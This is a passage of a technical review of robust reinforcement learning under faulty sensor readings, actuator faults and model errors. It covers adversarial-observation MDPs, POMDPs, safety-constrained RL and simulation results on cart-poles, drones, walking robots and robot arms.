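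where *R* is the reward and the sum runs over the next states *s′*. In each state, the agent can compare its actions one by one, assume the worst for each and take the best of them. Some single action always achieves this maximum, and it is the same action at every visit. With finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy therefore exists that is both stationary (the same at all times) and deterministic (one action per state).

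The assumption of rectangular uncertainty is convenient but pessimistic. A worn brake is equally worn in every state, but the assumption lets the brake's strength vary between states and take whichever value does the most harm in each. Under looser assumptions, a policy that sometimes chooses actions at random can do better than any deterministic one.

Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial MDP leaves the transition probabilities alone and changes only the observation. For each true state *s*, a set *B*(*s*) contains the readings that the sensor might give, such as all distances within 20 centimetres of the truth. The agent receives the worst reading *ŝ* in that set and acts on it, but the world moves on from *s*. For a fixed policy π, the value satisfies

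*V*(*s*) = min over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of [ Σ π(*a* given *ŝ*) × Σ *p*(*s′* given *s*,*a*) × (*R*(*s*,*a*,*s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*)) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Repeated calculation with this equation converges on the policy's worst-case value.

Finding the best policy is much harder than evaluating a given one. In the robust MDP, the agent knows which state it is in and can choose an action for that state alone. When readings can be wrong, the same reading can come from several true states, so the agent has to make one choice for all of them, and an improvement for one state can harm another.

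Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this in an example with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and 1 for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. Every other choice earns nothing. The sensor may report any of the three states, whatever the true state is. With γ = 0.99, the values are as follows.

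| Policy and readings | Start in 1 | Start in 2 | Start in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3; accurate readings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3; worst readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move one time in ten | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The policy that is perfect with accurate readings earns no reward with the worst possible ones, because a wrong reading can always trigger the wrong action. So does any deterministic policy that stays after one reading and moves after another. A policy that ignores the reading and chooses at random earns 50 from every starting state, because wrong readings can't affect its choices. No deterministic policy matches that in all three states.

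No policy that depends only on the present reading is best in every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay when it is in either one. The sensor may report state 1 in both, so the agent must also always stay when it reads "state 1". It then never leaves state 1, where it earns 0 instead of a possible 50. This proves Zhang and colleagues' theorem that a state-adversarial MDP may have no optimal Markovian policy.

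The theorem depends on a strict definition of "optimal", under which one policy must be the best from every starting state. If the designers fix the starting state, or specify how likely each one is, a finite problem like this has a best memoryless policy, though that policy may have to choose actions at random. The last row of the table applies Zhang and colleagues' rules to a policy they did not consider, and shows that there are better compromises than the coin toss.

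The more serious problem is that every surviving policy in this example ignores the sensor. The warehouse cart would have the same problem if a dirty scanner might report "clear" with a person ahead. Any policy that lets the cart move on a "clear" reading can then hit someone, so the only policy that is safe against the worst reading is to keep the cart still at all times.

### Known noise and the use of memory

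Real scanners don't always give the worst reading, and engineers can often estimate their error rates. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes these estimates, and the agent combines them with its past readings and actions to work out how likely each possible current state is.

The cart shows why the past matters. Suppose its scanner misses a person in one reading out of ten and never reports a person who isn't there. The aisle was certainly clear one step ago, and the new reading is "clear". Somebody walks in with probability 0.1, so the chance that a person is there unseen is

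0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1 per cent

Rolling at a person gives an average reward of −79.8 and rolling down a clear aisle gives 1, so the expected immediate reward of rolling is about +0.1. If the scanner showed a person one step ago and the cart waited, the chance of an unseen person after the same "clear" reading is 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9.1 per cent, because people leave half the time. The expected reward of rolling is then −6.3. The cart should roll in the first situation and wait in the second, but a policy that uses only the present reading has to do the same thing in both.

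Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, proved that a state-adversarial MDP becomes a POMDP if the rule that produces the wrong readings is fixed. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on history. They tested this on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1, where the agent's observed position could be one square away from the true one. Under the worst such errors, an agent following a policy that was optimal with accurate readings repeatedly walked into a trap. Given the same error pattern, a POMDP solver produced a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the perfect reward. The test involved no neural network, so the weakness came from the policy's reliance on the present reading and not from a trained network.

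Memory helps even more if it holds information from a second source. Suppose the agent in the three-state example can tell whether it has just earned a reward. It can then start by staying once. If it earned 1, it is in state 2 or 3 and should keep staying. If it earned nothing, it must be in state 1, so it moves once and stays from then on. This policy is worth 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others, although the position sensor is as bad as before.

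A POMDP can recommend bad actions if its probabilities are wrong. The cart's calculation assumes that each reading has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing a person, but a smear on the scanner's window can hide the same person from every scan. Moving to a site with different floors and light would change both friction and visibility. A planner that detects only a mismatch between its predictions and the readings can't determine which of the two to correct. Solving a POMDP exactly is also practical only for small problems, so Zhang and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier readings, as an approximate memory.

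### A bound on the lost value

The 2020 work by Zhang and colleagues also sets an upper limit on how much value the worst readings can take from a policy. The limit depends on *D*, the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any reading allowed for that state. If the only actions are braking and not braking, this distance is simply the difference in the probability of braking. The bound is

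lost value ≤ α × *D*, where α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

A policy that acts the same on every reading has *D* = 0 and loses nothing, as with the coin toss above. For other policies the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802, while no policy's value can exceed 100. Once the action probabilities differ by about 0.005, the bound reaches 100, the most any policy could lose. A deterministic rule such as "brake at 15 m or less" has *D* = 1 wherever an allowed error can move the reading across the threshold. In the three-state example, the bound on the perfect policy's loss is 19,802, but the true loss is 100.

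The large constant is partly justified, however. Suppose that an agent earns 1 per step until it makes an irreversible mistake, after which it earns nothing, and that wrong readings raise the chance of this mistake from 0 to 0.005 per step. Its value falls from 100 to about 67, a loss of about 33, where the bound allows 99. Half a per cent per step is therefore a large change in behaviour when the agent decides ten times a second and can't undo a mistake. The bound is still no use for certifying a vehicle, but it helped in practice by suggesting a training method.

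### Training policies to react less to small errors

The method adds a penalty to training. For every state that the agent visits, it estimates how far the policy's action could shift if the reading varied within the allowed set. For a policy that picks its action at random around a mean μ with a fixed spread σ, the penalty is proportional to the largest value of

(μ(*ŝ*) − μ(*s*))² / σ²

over the readings *ŝ* in *B*(*s*). One version of the method searches for this largest value. Another calculates an upper limit on it that covers every reading in the set.

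In 2020 the penalty clearly improved on earlier methods. The main tests used simulated walking robots that score points mainly for moving forward, and every normalised state variable could contain a small error. An ordinary policy for Humanoid, a robot with 376 state variables, scored 5,271 with accurate readings and 884 under the worst perturbation that Zhang and colleagues found. With the search version of the penalty, it scored 6,624 with accurate readings and 6,074 under the worst perturbation. Training directly on perturbed readings, a simpler approach, largely prevented the robot from learning, and it scored below 250 even with accurate readings. Hopper, a one-legged robot, benefited less from the penalty. Its score under the worst perturbation rose from 734 to 1,403, still 60 per cent below its score with accurate readings.

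The video game experiments in the same work show that a policy can do well in tests without a guarantee that covers all its actions. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range cut an ordinary policy's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. A policy trained with the penalty still scored 21, and it was mathematically guaranteed that no change of that size could alter any of its actions. In RoadRunner, a policy trained in the same way also kept its score in the tests, but the guarantee covered only 47.5 per cent of its actions.

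The walking robots' scores had no such guarantee, and in 2021 Zhang and colleagues found perturbations that lowered them further than any in the earlier tests. For an ordinary policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the strongest of the earlier perturbations left a score of 489. A perturbation learned by RL lowered it to −660, and the robot ran the wrong way. A low score in these tests proves that harm is possible, but even a high score doesn't rule it out, because testers may not have found the worst reading yet.

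Zhang and colleagues then alternated between training the policy and training the perturbation, each against the latest version of the other, and gave some policies a memory. They trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's average scores for HalfCheetah and for Ant, a four-legged robot.

| Training | Ant, accurate readings | Ant, worst found | HalfCheetah, accurate readings | HalfCheetah, worst found |
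|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Penalty from 2020 | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Alternating, with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Alternating, with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone gave no protection, which fits the theory that an agent can learn to discount bad readings only if it meets some in training. The penalty protected HalfCheetah but halved its normal score. The combination did best against perturbation on all four robots in the study, though on Hopper it still lost nearly half its score.

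All these figures are rewards for covering ground. A robot that falls over and one that runs into somebody may lose the same number of points, so the results can't show whether a policy has become safer for people.

### Safety limits and tempting policies

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) models reward and harm separately. It uses a constrained MDP, in which each step has a reward and a cost, and the cost is above zero when the agent does something unsafe. The best policy has the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit κ.

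Usually some policies would earn more reward by breaking the limit, as a delivery vehicle might by speeding. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if its reward is higher than that of the best permitted policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no permitted policy can earn more than the best permitted one.

They go on to prove that, where tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. Suppose it did not. Say the limit is 5, and the supposedly best policy has a cost of 3 and a reward of 100, while a tempting policy has a cost of 23 and a reward of 150. Before each run, let the agent use the tempting policy with probability

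(5 − 3) / (23 − 3) = 0.1

and the other policy the rest of the time. The mixture has an expected cost of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5, which is allowed, and an expected reward of 105. The first policy was therefore not the best after all. The same trick works for any policy with cost to spare.

The proof requires policies that can draw a random number at the start of a run and remember it, although Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold without this in most environments. The proof also covers only averages. The mixture in the example meets the limit on average, but in one run out of ten it follows a policy with more than four times the permitted cost, so the limit does little to protect people nearby during that run.

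An optimal policy thus has no safety margin, and any wrong reading that increases its cost breaks the limit. Less obviously, any pattern of wrong readings that increases its reward also breaks the limit. The policy combined with the wrong readings behaves like another policy that acts on the true state. If that policy earns more reward than the best permitted one, it is a tempting policy, and every tempting policy breaks the limit.

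Liu and colleagues remark that an operator would probably notice a vehicle that arrives late but not one that arrives early. An accidental fault could go unnoticed for the same reason. If a warehouse cart's scanner misses people, the cart stops less often, so its deliveries per hour may go up as it becomes more dangerous.

They also give bounds on the added cost. If wrong readings affect only one step, the expected cost rises by at most

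2 × *K* × ε × *C* × [*p* + γ/(1 − γ)]

Here *K* measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the reading, ε is the largest allowed error, *C* is the highest cost of one step, and *p* is the highest probability that an action leads directly to an unsafe state. Liu and colleagues infer from *p* that a safe policy should keep its distance from danger, which is good advice, but the formula gives it little support. With the discount of 0.995 from their experiments, γ/(1 − γ) is 199 and *p* is at most 1, so distance from danger changes the bound by at most half a per cent. Their bound for a whole run is even looser. With *C* = 1 and a limit of 5, it exceeds 200, the highest possible cost, once *K* × ε passes about 0.0012.

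### What happened to the safety limits in simulation

The experiments used a simulated car, drone and four-legged robot, each with two tasks. In "Run", the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In "Circle", it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area and incurs cost for leaving that area. The cost limit was 5 per run, and runs lasted 100 to 300 steps. Liu and colleagues tested each policy with accurate readings and with five kinds of perturbation, including random noise of the same maximum size. In the table, robust training used reward-raising perturbations, and the last column shows how much less reward it earned than ordinary training when readings were accurate.

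| Robot and task | Ordinary policy, accurate readings | Ordinary policy, random noise | Ordinary policy, worst of five | Robust policy, worst of five | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 12.3 | 49% |
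| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34% |

All six ordinary policies stayed within the limit with accurate readings, and all six exceeded it many times over in the worst case. The car in "Run" fits the theory best. When Liu and colleagues perturbed its readings to raise the reward, the reward rose by 11 per cent, from 561 to 625, and the safety cost rose from almost nothing to 184 in 200 steps. When they chose readings to reduce the reward as much as possible, the reward fell to 497 and the safety cost was zero.

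The results do not match the theory exactly. The theorem describes optimal policies with a cost of exactly 5, but four of the trained policies had costs below 1.5, so they failed despite having some margin. On the circle, the perturbation meant to raise the reward cut it by a third for the car and by more than 80 per cent for the drone. The costs rose above the limit there too, but not for the reason given in the proof.

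To make policies robust, Liu and colleagues trained them on perturbed readings and increased the permitted error gradually, because strong perturbations at the start can stop a policy from learning. This reduced the worst costs by 71 to almost 100 per cent. Three of the six robust policies still exceeded the cost limit of 5, and most lost a third or more of their normal reward. Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison, was less dependable. It lowered the car's worst cost in "Run" to 14 but left Ant's at 123, no better than with ordinary training.

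In principle, a policy that keeps to the limit under the cost-maximising perturbation keeps to it under every perturbation of that size. This guarantee is fragile in practice because the search for that perturbation can fail. It evidently failed for one version of the robust car policy, which had a cost of 1.4 on the circle under the perturbation that was supposed to maximise cost, and 9.0 under the one that was supposed to maximise reward.

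### From worst cases to random faults

A true worst-case guarantee also covers random faults, as long as the errors stay within the range it assumes. If no reading within 20 centimetres of the truth can make a policy exceed its cost limit, then noise, bias and drift of up to 20 centimetres can't either, whatever their probabilities. But a policy that stays within its cost limit under random faults may still lack a worst-case guarantee, because a disastrous reading may be possible but almost never occur.

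The gap between worst-case and random errors grows with the number of readings. Suppose an action depends equally on *n* readings, each with an error of up to ε. In the worst case, all the errors push the action the same way and shift it by *n* × ε. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the typical shift is ε × √(*n*/3), which is smaller by a factor of √(3*n*). That factor is 1.7 for a single distance reading, about 6 for Hopper's 11 state variables and about 34 for Humanoid's 376. Neural networks are not this simple, but the calculation helps explain why random noise did not lower the score of Humanoid's ordinary policy, while the worst perturbation removed most of it.

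In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, random noise reduced the reward of ordinary policies by 7 to 34 per cent on four robots, while the worst perturbation reduced it by 76 per cent or more. Random noise had a more serious effect on safety limits. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it was enough on its own to take the ordinary policy over the limit in four of the six settings. A designer can't dismiss worst-case failures as artificial merely because nobody is choosing the readings.

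Real sensor errors are not always independent. Errors from a tilted lidar or a dirty window add up instead of cancelling out, so their effect can be much closer to the worst case than you would expect from a test with random noise.

These results are hard to apply to broken sensors, mainly because they assume a limit on the size of the error. In most cases, the experiments allowed errors of a few hundredths on a normalised scale, whereas a frozen lidar may still report 30 m when a person is 5 m away. A guarantee that covered this fault would have to allow errors of 25 m. Every reading of 30 m could then mean a person at 5 m, so the vehicle could never safely drive using that sensor alone. For faults this large, the agent needs other information, such as earlier readings or a second sensor that doesn't fail in the same way.

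## Controlled experiments with learning agents and laser-guided robots

In theory, a wrong reading and a wrong model differ in where they enter the decision loop. Researchers can test this difference directly in a simulator by disturbing one trained agent's readings, its actions or the physics around it, one at a time, and recording how its score changes. The disturbances are hard to compare because half a radian of error in an angle has no natural equivalent in newtons of force from a motor. Most of these tests measure only lost reward, though a few record whether the agent broke a safety limit or hit something.

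### A cart, a pole and five shapes of disturbance

The cart-pole is a standard test in which a cart on a rail must keep a hinged pole upright and stay near the centre. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), Glossop, Panerati and colleagues trained agents on an undisturbed cart-pole, then added errors to the readings of position, angle and the two speeds, added force to the motor's command, or pushed the top of the pole. The push imitates wind or a bump rather than a parameter error, such as a wrong value for the pole's length. The paper classes it as a disturbance of the dynamics.

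Four algorithms produced the agents. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of experience, uses it to improve the policy a little, then discards it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains an actor network, which chooses actions, alongside a critic network, which predicts the reward that will follow. It stores and reuses old experience, and it encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. The other two, RARL and RAP, are meant to make the agent robust by training it against one or several opponents that learn to destabilise it.

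Each step of a run scores exp(−*J*), where *J* is a weighted sum of squared distances from the target state and of squared motor effort. A still, upright pole in the right place scores 1, and a badly misplaced one scores close to 0. The final score is the average over the steps the run lasted, up to 250, so it reflects how well the agent balanced the pole before it fell more than the fall itself.

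The disturbances had five shapes over time, and most of them match a form of sensor fault when applied to the readings. White noise is random scatter, a step is a bias that appears suddenly, and a sawtooth is a drift that keeps resetting. An impulse is a false value that lasts for two time steps. A triangle wave climbs like the sawtooth but falls gradually.

| Shape | Added to the readings | Added to the motor force | Push on the pole |
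|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Small loss | Small loss | Steady loss as noise grows |
| Step | Sharp loss once balance fails | Sharp loss once balance fails; PPO nearly ideal up to 5 N | Large loss at low levels |
| Two-step impulse | Almost no loss, even for very large errors | Sudden failure | Sudden failure |
| Sawtooth | Score soon falls to zero | PPO loses least | Low robustness |
| Triangle | Score falls to zero even sooner | Much like the sawtooth | Much like the sawtooth |

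Glossop and colleagues conclude that the agents withstood disturbed actions better than disturbed readings or dynamics. This is a reasonable summary of the whole set, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of any one fault. A two-step impulse did the least harm when it affected the readings and was one of the most harmful when it affected the actions. After two false readings, correct ones return while the pole is still nearly upright, whereas a sudden shove leaves the pole falling, which accurate readings can't undo. With a sawtooth, the agent never gets correct readings for long enough to recover.

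Training against opponents, as RARL and RAP do, made little difference. PPO, which has no special protection, did about as well, and better in several of the tests.

### Rankings that change with the task

In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested cart-poles and simulated quadrotor drones and recorded safety separately from reward. They added white noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 unit to every reading, and varied physical quantities such as pole length and drone mass on the same numerical scale. To disturb actions, they added a constant push of up to 1 unit that began at step 20, lasted 80 steps and then faded by a tenth per step. The table gives results for PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for breaking safety limits. The first number is reward and the second is the proportion of constraint violations.

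| Task | Noisy readings | Disturbed actions | Varied dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance | 45; 40% | 99; 27% | 87; 27% |
| Cart-pole, follow a path | 70; 35% | 95; 18% | 91; 21% |
| Drone, hold position | 164; 13% | 58; 52% | 142; 28% |
| Drone, follow a path | 218; 48% | 104; 81% | 203; 58% |

Noisy readings reduced reward the most and caused the most violations for the cart-pole. For the drone, they did the least harm on both measures, and disturbed actions did the most. The difference is probably partly due to scale, since a push that barely moves a cart can overwhelm the rotors of a small drone.

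Reward was a bad guide to safety in these tests. When the drone followed a path with noisy readings, PPO-Lagrangian got the highest reward of the seven methods but had a violation rate of 48 per cent. Another algorithm, CUP, got 31 per cent less reward but had a violation rate of only 4 per cent.

Wan and colleagues' own method is an addition to existing algorithms. During training, it shifts each state by random errors of ten different sizes, estimates the value of every shifted state, and combines the estimates using learned weights that give more influence to the worse ones. The agent therefore learns to avoid states where a small deviation would have bad results. Added to PPO-Lagrangian, the method cut violations on the drone's path from 48 to 28 per cent under noisy readings and lowered the reward by only 8 per cent. On the cart-pole's path, the same addition raised the reward from 70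 to 91 but also raised violations slightly, from 35 to 38 per cent.

Their proof of robustness deals with uncertain transitions and doesn't cover noisy readings, so the gains under noisy readings are an experimental result.

*HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a sensor fault with a parameter error. Agents were trained with accurate information and then given either noisy measurements or a wrong value for a physical parameter that the policy uses. In the first task, the agent must calm a chaotic wave, described by the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, using eight sensors and eight actuators. In the second, a particle must swim to a target through two swirling currents. The measurements are the local rotation of the flow and the particle's position relative to the target, and the parameters are the strength and frequency of the currents.

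The next table shows single test runs from the same starting point. Rewards closer to zero are better. The wave runs had 20 per cent measurement noise and 30 per cent parameter errors, while the particle runs had 40 per cent for both.

| Task and agent | Accurate information | Noisy readings | Wrong parameter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, HypEMBER | −53.6 | −67.1 | −61.1 | −76.7 |
| Wave, SUNRISE | −59.4 | −70.8 | −73.7 | −84.7 |
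| Wave, HypeRL | −52.6 | −68.1 | −66.7 | −89.1 |
| Particle, HypEMBER | −9.8 | −315.9 | −9.1 | −307.8 |
| Particle, SUNRISE | −8.8 | −629.8 | −8.3 | −631.4 |
| Particle, HypeRL | −44.7 | −376.6 | −155.2 | −368.1 |

For the wave, noisy readings and a wrong parameter reduced performance by similar amounts, though the wrong parameter affected SUNRISE slightly more. For the particle, noisy readings severely reduced performance, while two of the three agents did as well with the wrong parameter as with the right one. This is probably because, as with the delivery vehicle, feedback can correct for a wrong parameter but not for an error in the reading it relies on.

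The size of the loss in reward can be misleading because a run ends when the particle reaches the target and otherwise continues for up to 800 steps, with a penalty at each one. A particle that keeps narrowly missing could lose far more reward than one that takes a clumsy route and arrives. The results also come from single runs, and neither task has a penalty for unsafe behavior or anything to collide with.

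HypEMBER trains several actors and critics and can choose the action with the best average prediction after subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the critics. For the wave, this cautious choice helped with noisy readings but not with wrong parameters, although the same random-number generator produced both errors. A measure that protects an agent from one kind of error may therefore do nothing against the other.

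In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a common test bench with more than 60 tasks, in which a user can disturb the readings, rewards, actions or surroundings. They tested disturbed readings and actions on the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, using random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. The score of the learning algorithm PPO fell quickly as the errors grew, especially when the policy had trained without them. Another algorithm, OMPO, lost much of its reward when they varied the wind and gravity for the four-legged robot Ant, with gravity between 9.8 and 19.6 m/s². Because the algorithms and robots differed, the two results don't show whether faulty readings or changed physics do more harm.

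In one safety test on a simulated two-legged walker, Gu and colleagues disturbed the safety cost that the agent receives during training, with errors of 0.15 or 0.3. A real equivalent would be a bumper switch that misses some collisions and registers others that never happened, so the robot learns from a false record of the harm it does. The performance of one safe-learning algorithm, CRPO, soon deteriorated. Another, PCRPO, held up and even did better with some disturbance than without, which the researchers take as a sign that moderate disturbance can help training.

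### Why equal numbers are not equal disturbances

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, warn that noise levels in sensor readings and in actions are not directly comparable. They trained SAC on three simulated walking robots and added noise to either the readings or the actions. Reading noise of at most 0.05 badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, whereas action noise made a noticeable difference only at higher levels, up to 0.3. An error in a reading reaches the policy at full size, while an error in an action first passes through the robot's body, which may absorb most of it, so these figures do not show that learning is six times as sensitive to noise in readings.

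A calculation for a cart shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a 1 kg cart has a controller that acts 50 times a second. A force error of 1 N for one step changes the cart's speed by 0.02 m/s and its position by 0.2 mm. An error of 1 m in the position reading shifts the cart's apparent position 5,000 times as far in the same step, yet both errors appear as "1" on the axis of a graph. The comparison changes if the errors last, because a constant force error keeps adding speed, while a constant reading error stays at 1 m.

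The units also differ within a single observation. White noise of size 0.5 on a cart-pole means half a metre for the cart's position and half a radian, or 29 degrees, for the pole's angle. Half a metre may be tolerable on a long rail, but a pole that seems to swing by 29 degrees between readings is more serious. Bordne and Biedenkapp regard equal noise on every reading as a limitation of their experiments.

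To estimate the real effect of action noise, Bordne and Biedenkapp repeatedly restarted the simulator from the same physical state, applied an action with and without noise, and measured how far each reading differed afterwards. A researcher could in principle use this method to choose action noise that moves the next readings by about as much as the reading noise does. The match would still be incomplete, because action noise changes what really happens, which the agent can observe and respond to, while reading noise hides what happened and makes the task partially observable. Bordne and Biedenkapp say they can't tell how much of the harm comes from this loss of information and how much from errors in the readings that matter most for choosing an action.

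Several comparisons are still valid despite the objection because they don't depend on a common unit. Researchers can compare different agents under the same disturbance, as Wan and colleagues did with CUP and PPO-Lagrangian. They can also keep an error in the same place and change only its timing. When errors affected only the readings, Glossop and colleagues' agents coped with a huge error that lasted two steps but failed when the error kept returning.

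The reversal between cart-pole and drone also holds up. Because the same three settings produce one order of harm on the cart and another on the drone, neither test supports a general ranking of sensor faults, actuator faults and model errors. A finding that sensor readings are the weak point applies only to the agent, task and size of error tested.

A fairer test would have a practical reason for the size of each fault. An engineer could take the largest lidar error in the manufacturer's specification and the worst brake wear that would pass inspection, and compare the damage. Or the test could use two equally harmful faults, like the delivery vehicle's lidar bias and weak brakes, which caused nearly the same impact speed, and show which one the agent can recover from. Glossop and colleagues came closer to the first approach by raising each disturbance until every agent failed. This gives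 limits in physical units, such as the 5 N that PPO could withstand, which an engineer can compare with the errors of a real motor.

### A frozen sensor and a slipping joint

Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to move its gripper to random points in space, then gave it one of two faults and time to relearn. In the first, the position sensor in the shoulder froze and reported −1.5 radians whatever the shoulder's actual angle. The software calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles, so this was wrong too. In the second, the elbow moved 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) too far at every command, as it might with a broken gear tooth.

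The slipping elbow is an actuator fault. It changes how the elbow responds to a command, so in a Markov decision process it changes the probability of each next state. The sensor readings remain accurate, so the policy can observe each overshoot and correct for it in its next command. The frozen sensor corrupts only the observation and does not affect the mechanics.

Schoepp and colleagues ran each test 30 times. In some runs, the agent kept what it had learned before the fault, and in others it started again with untrained networks. Scores closer to zero mean the gripper arrived faster and more accurately.

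| Algorithm and fault | Learning kept, at once | New networks, at once | Learning kept, after 30,000 steps | New networks, after 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, frozen sensor | −47.9 | −50.3 | About −24 | About −23 |
| SAC, slipping elbow | −3.0 | −24.3 | −1.0 | About −1.4 |
| PPO, frozen sensor | About −47.7 | About −47.7 | −47.5 | About −24 |
| PPO, slipping elbow | −2.0 | −29.2 | −1.0 to −1.7 | −1.0 to −1.7 |

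With the slipping elbow, the old policy still worked, and SAC improved from −3.0 to about −0.8 after 50,000 steps. With the frozen sensor, the old policy was barely better than an untrained one. Relearning roughly halved SAC's loss, but its score then levelled off at about −23, regardless of how much of the old learning it had kept. PPO with new networks eventually did better than SAC, but PPO with its old networks had hardly improved after 30,000 steps.

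The scores at the moment of the fault are hard to compare because, as in the other comparisons, the faults differ in size. A shoulder reading stuck at −1.5 radians can be wrong by a large angle, while the elbow slips by only 3 degrees. A smaller sensor error and a looser gear might have produced very different scores.

Comparing agents that keep their old networks after a fault with agents that start new ones is more reliable. Schoepp and colleagues also damaged a leg of the simulated Ant in four ways, by restricting the hip or ankle or by breaking the lower leg. After 300,000 steps of retraining, PPO scored two to nine times as high with its old networks as with new ones. The frozen sensor was the only one of the six faults in which the old networks clearly held PPO back. Most of what an agent knows about walking is still useful when a leg is damaged, but a false position reading leads it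 to choose the wrong actions until it unlearns its old responses to the readings.

The untrained SAC agents scored −50.3 with the frozen sensor and −24.3 with the slipping elbow. This gap is odd because untrained agents move their arms more or less at random and a frozen sensor doesn't change how an arm moves, so you would expect them to miss the target by similar distances under either fault. The slip may account for some of the gap. The simulator may also have calculated the reward from the false gripper position. In that case, part of the loss was an error in the score, and the agent that "recovered" had learned to bring the reported gripper position to the target while the real gripper went somewhere else. That would not make the arm any safer for a person working beside it.

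Relearning also poses a safety problem even with a correct reward, because the arm spends the 50,000 steps, about 0.6 hours of operation, trying out movements with a sensor that gives a false position. The experiment assumes that something has already detected the fault. A factory could let an arm relearn this way only if it kept people out of reach until the arm had finished. The scores don't measure what the arm would have struck while relearning.

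### Training with noisy readings

Designers can also expose an agent to faulty readings before it enters service, but random noise can ruin the training. When Glossop and colleagues added white noise to the cart-pole's readings during training, the score dropped suddenly to nearly zero. PPO and RAP both did better on noisy readings when trained without noise in the readings. Training with noise in the pushes on the pole helped slightly at high test noise levels, but those policies still scored far below the ideal, and doubling the training time for PPO did not help. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agents could not learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and of the noise at the same time.

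Bordne and Biedenkapp found a more specific cause in SAC. Its critic learns to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the reward just received plus its own prediction for the next state. If it overestimates the next state, the error feeds into the new estimate and can grow from one update to the next. On a four-legged running task with reading noise of 0.05, the critic's highest predictions became disproportionately large and training did not recover. Besides making the task harder, the noise made this known weakness of the learning algorithm more likely to appear.

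They also measured plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. At intervals, they gave the critic a small extra fitting task and recorded what fraction of the initial error it could remove. On the four-legged runner, more noise led to lower plasticity, and most of the runs that learned nothing had lost nearly all their plasticity. Most of the decline came early, when the stored experience consisted largely of bad actions and noisy readings.

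Every 200,000 steps, the researchers replaced the actor and critic networks with untrained ones, which then learned from the stored experience. Across the three tasks, the advantage of these resets over ordinary SAC grew with the noise in the readings. But the resets brought no benefit on the easiest task, and on a humanoid walking task, all four versions of the algorithm ended at about the same level under the strongest noise.

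Other results favour training with noise. On HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues found that disturbances harmed PPO most when it had not trained with them. The experiments with worst-case readings also gave mixed results, and gradually increasing the errors helped. The amount of noise and when it begins seem to matter as much as whether there is any.

An agent that fails to learn scores poorly in its first test, so nobody would put it in a building with people. An agent trained only on clean sensor readings is more dangerous because it can pass every test with clean readings and then fail when the sensor does. A developer who stops training with noise to improve the agent's score may leave it with a weakness that those tests don't reveal.

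### Lidar in corridors and forests

Random noise is easier to reduce on a laser-guided robot than on the cart-pole, because a lidar hits a wall with many beams, while the cart-pole has only one reading for each quantity. If each beam's distance is typically off by 10 cm and the errors are independent, the average over 25 beams that hit the same flat surface is typically off by only 2 cm. A neural network can learn to combine neighbouring beams in a similar way. Averaging doesn't help against a bias or a patch of mud that affects all 25 beams.

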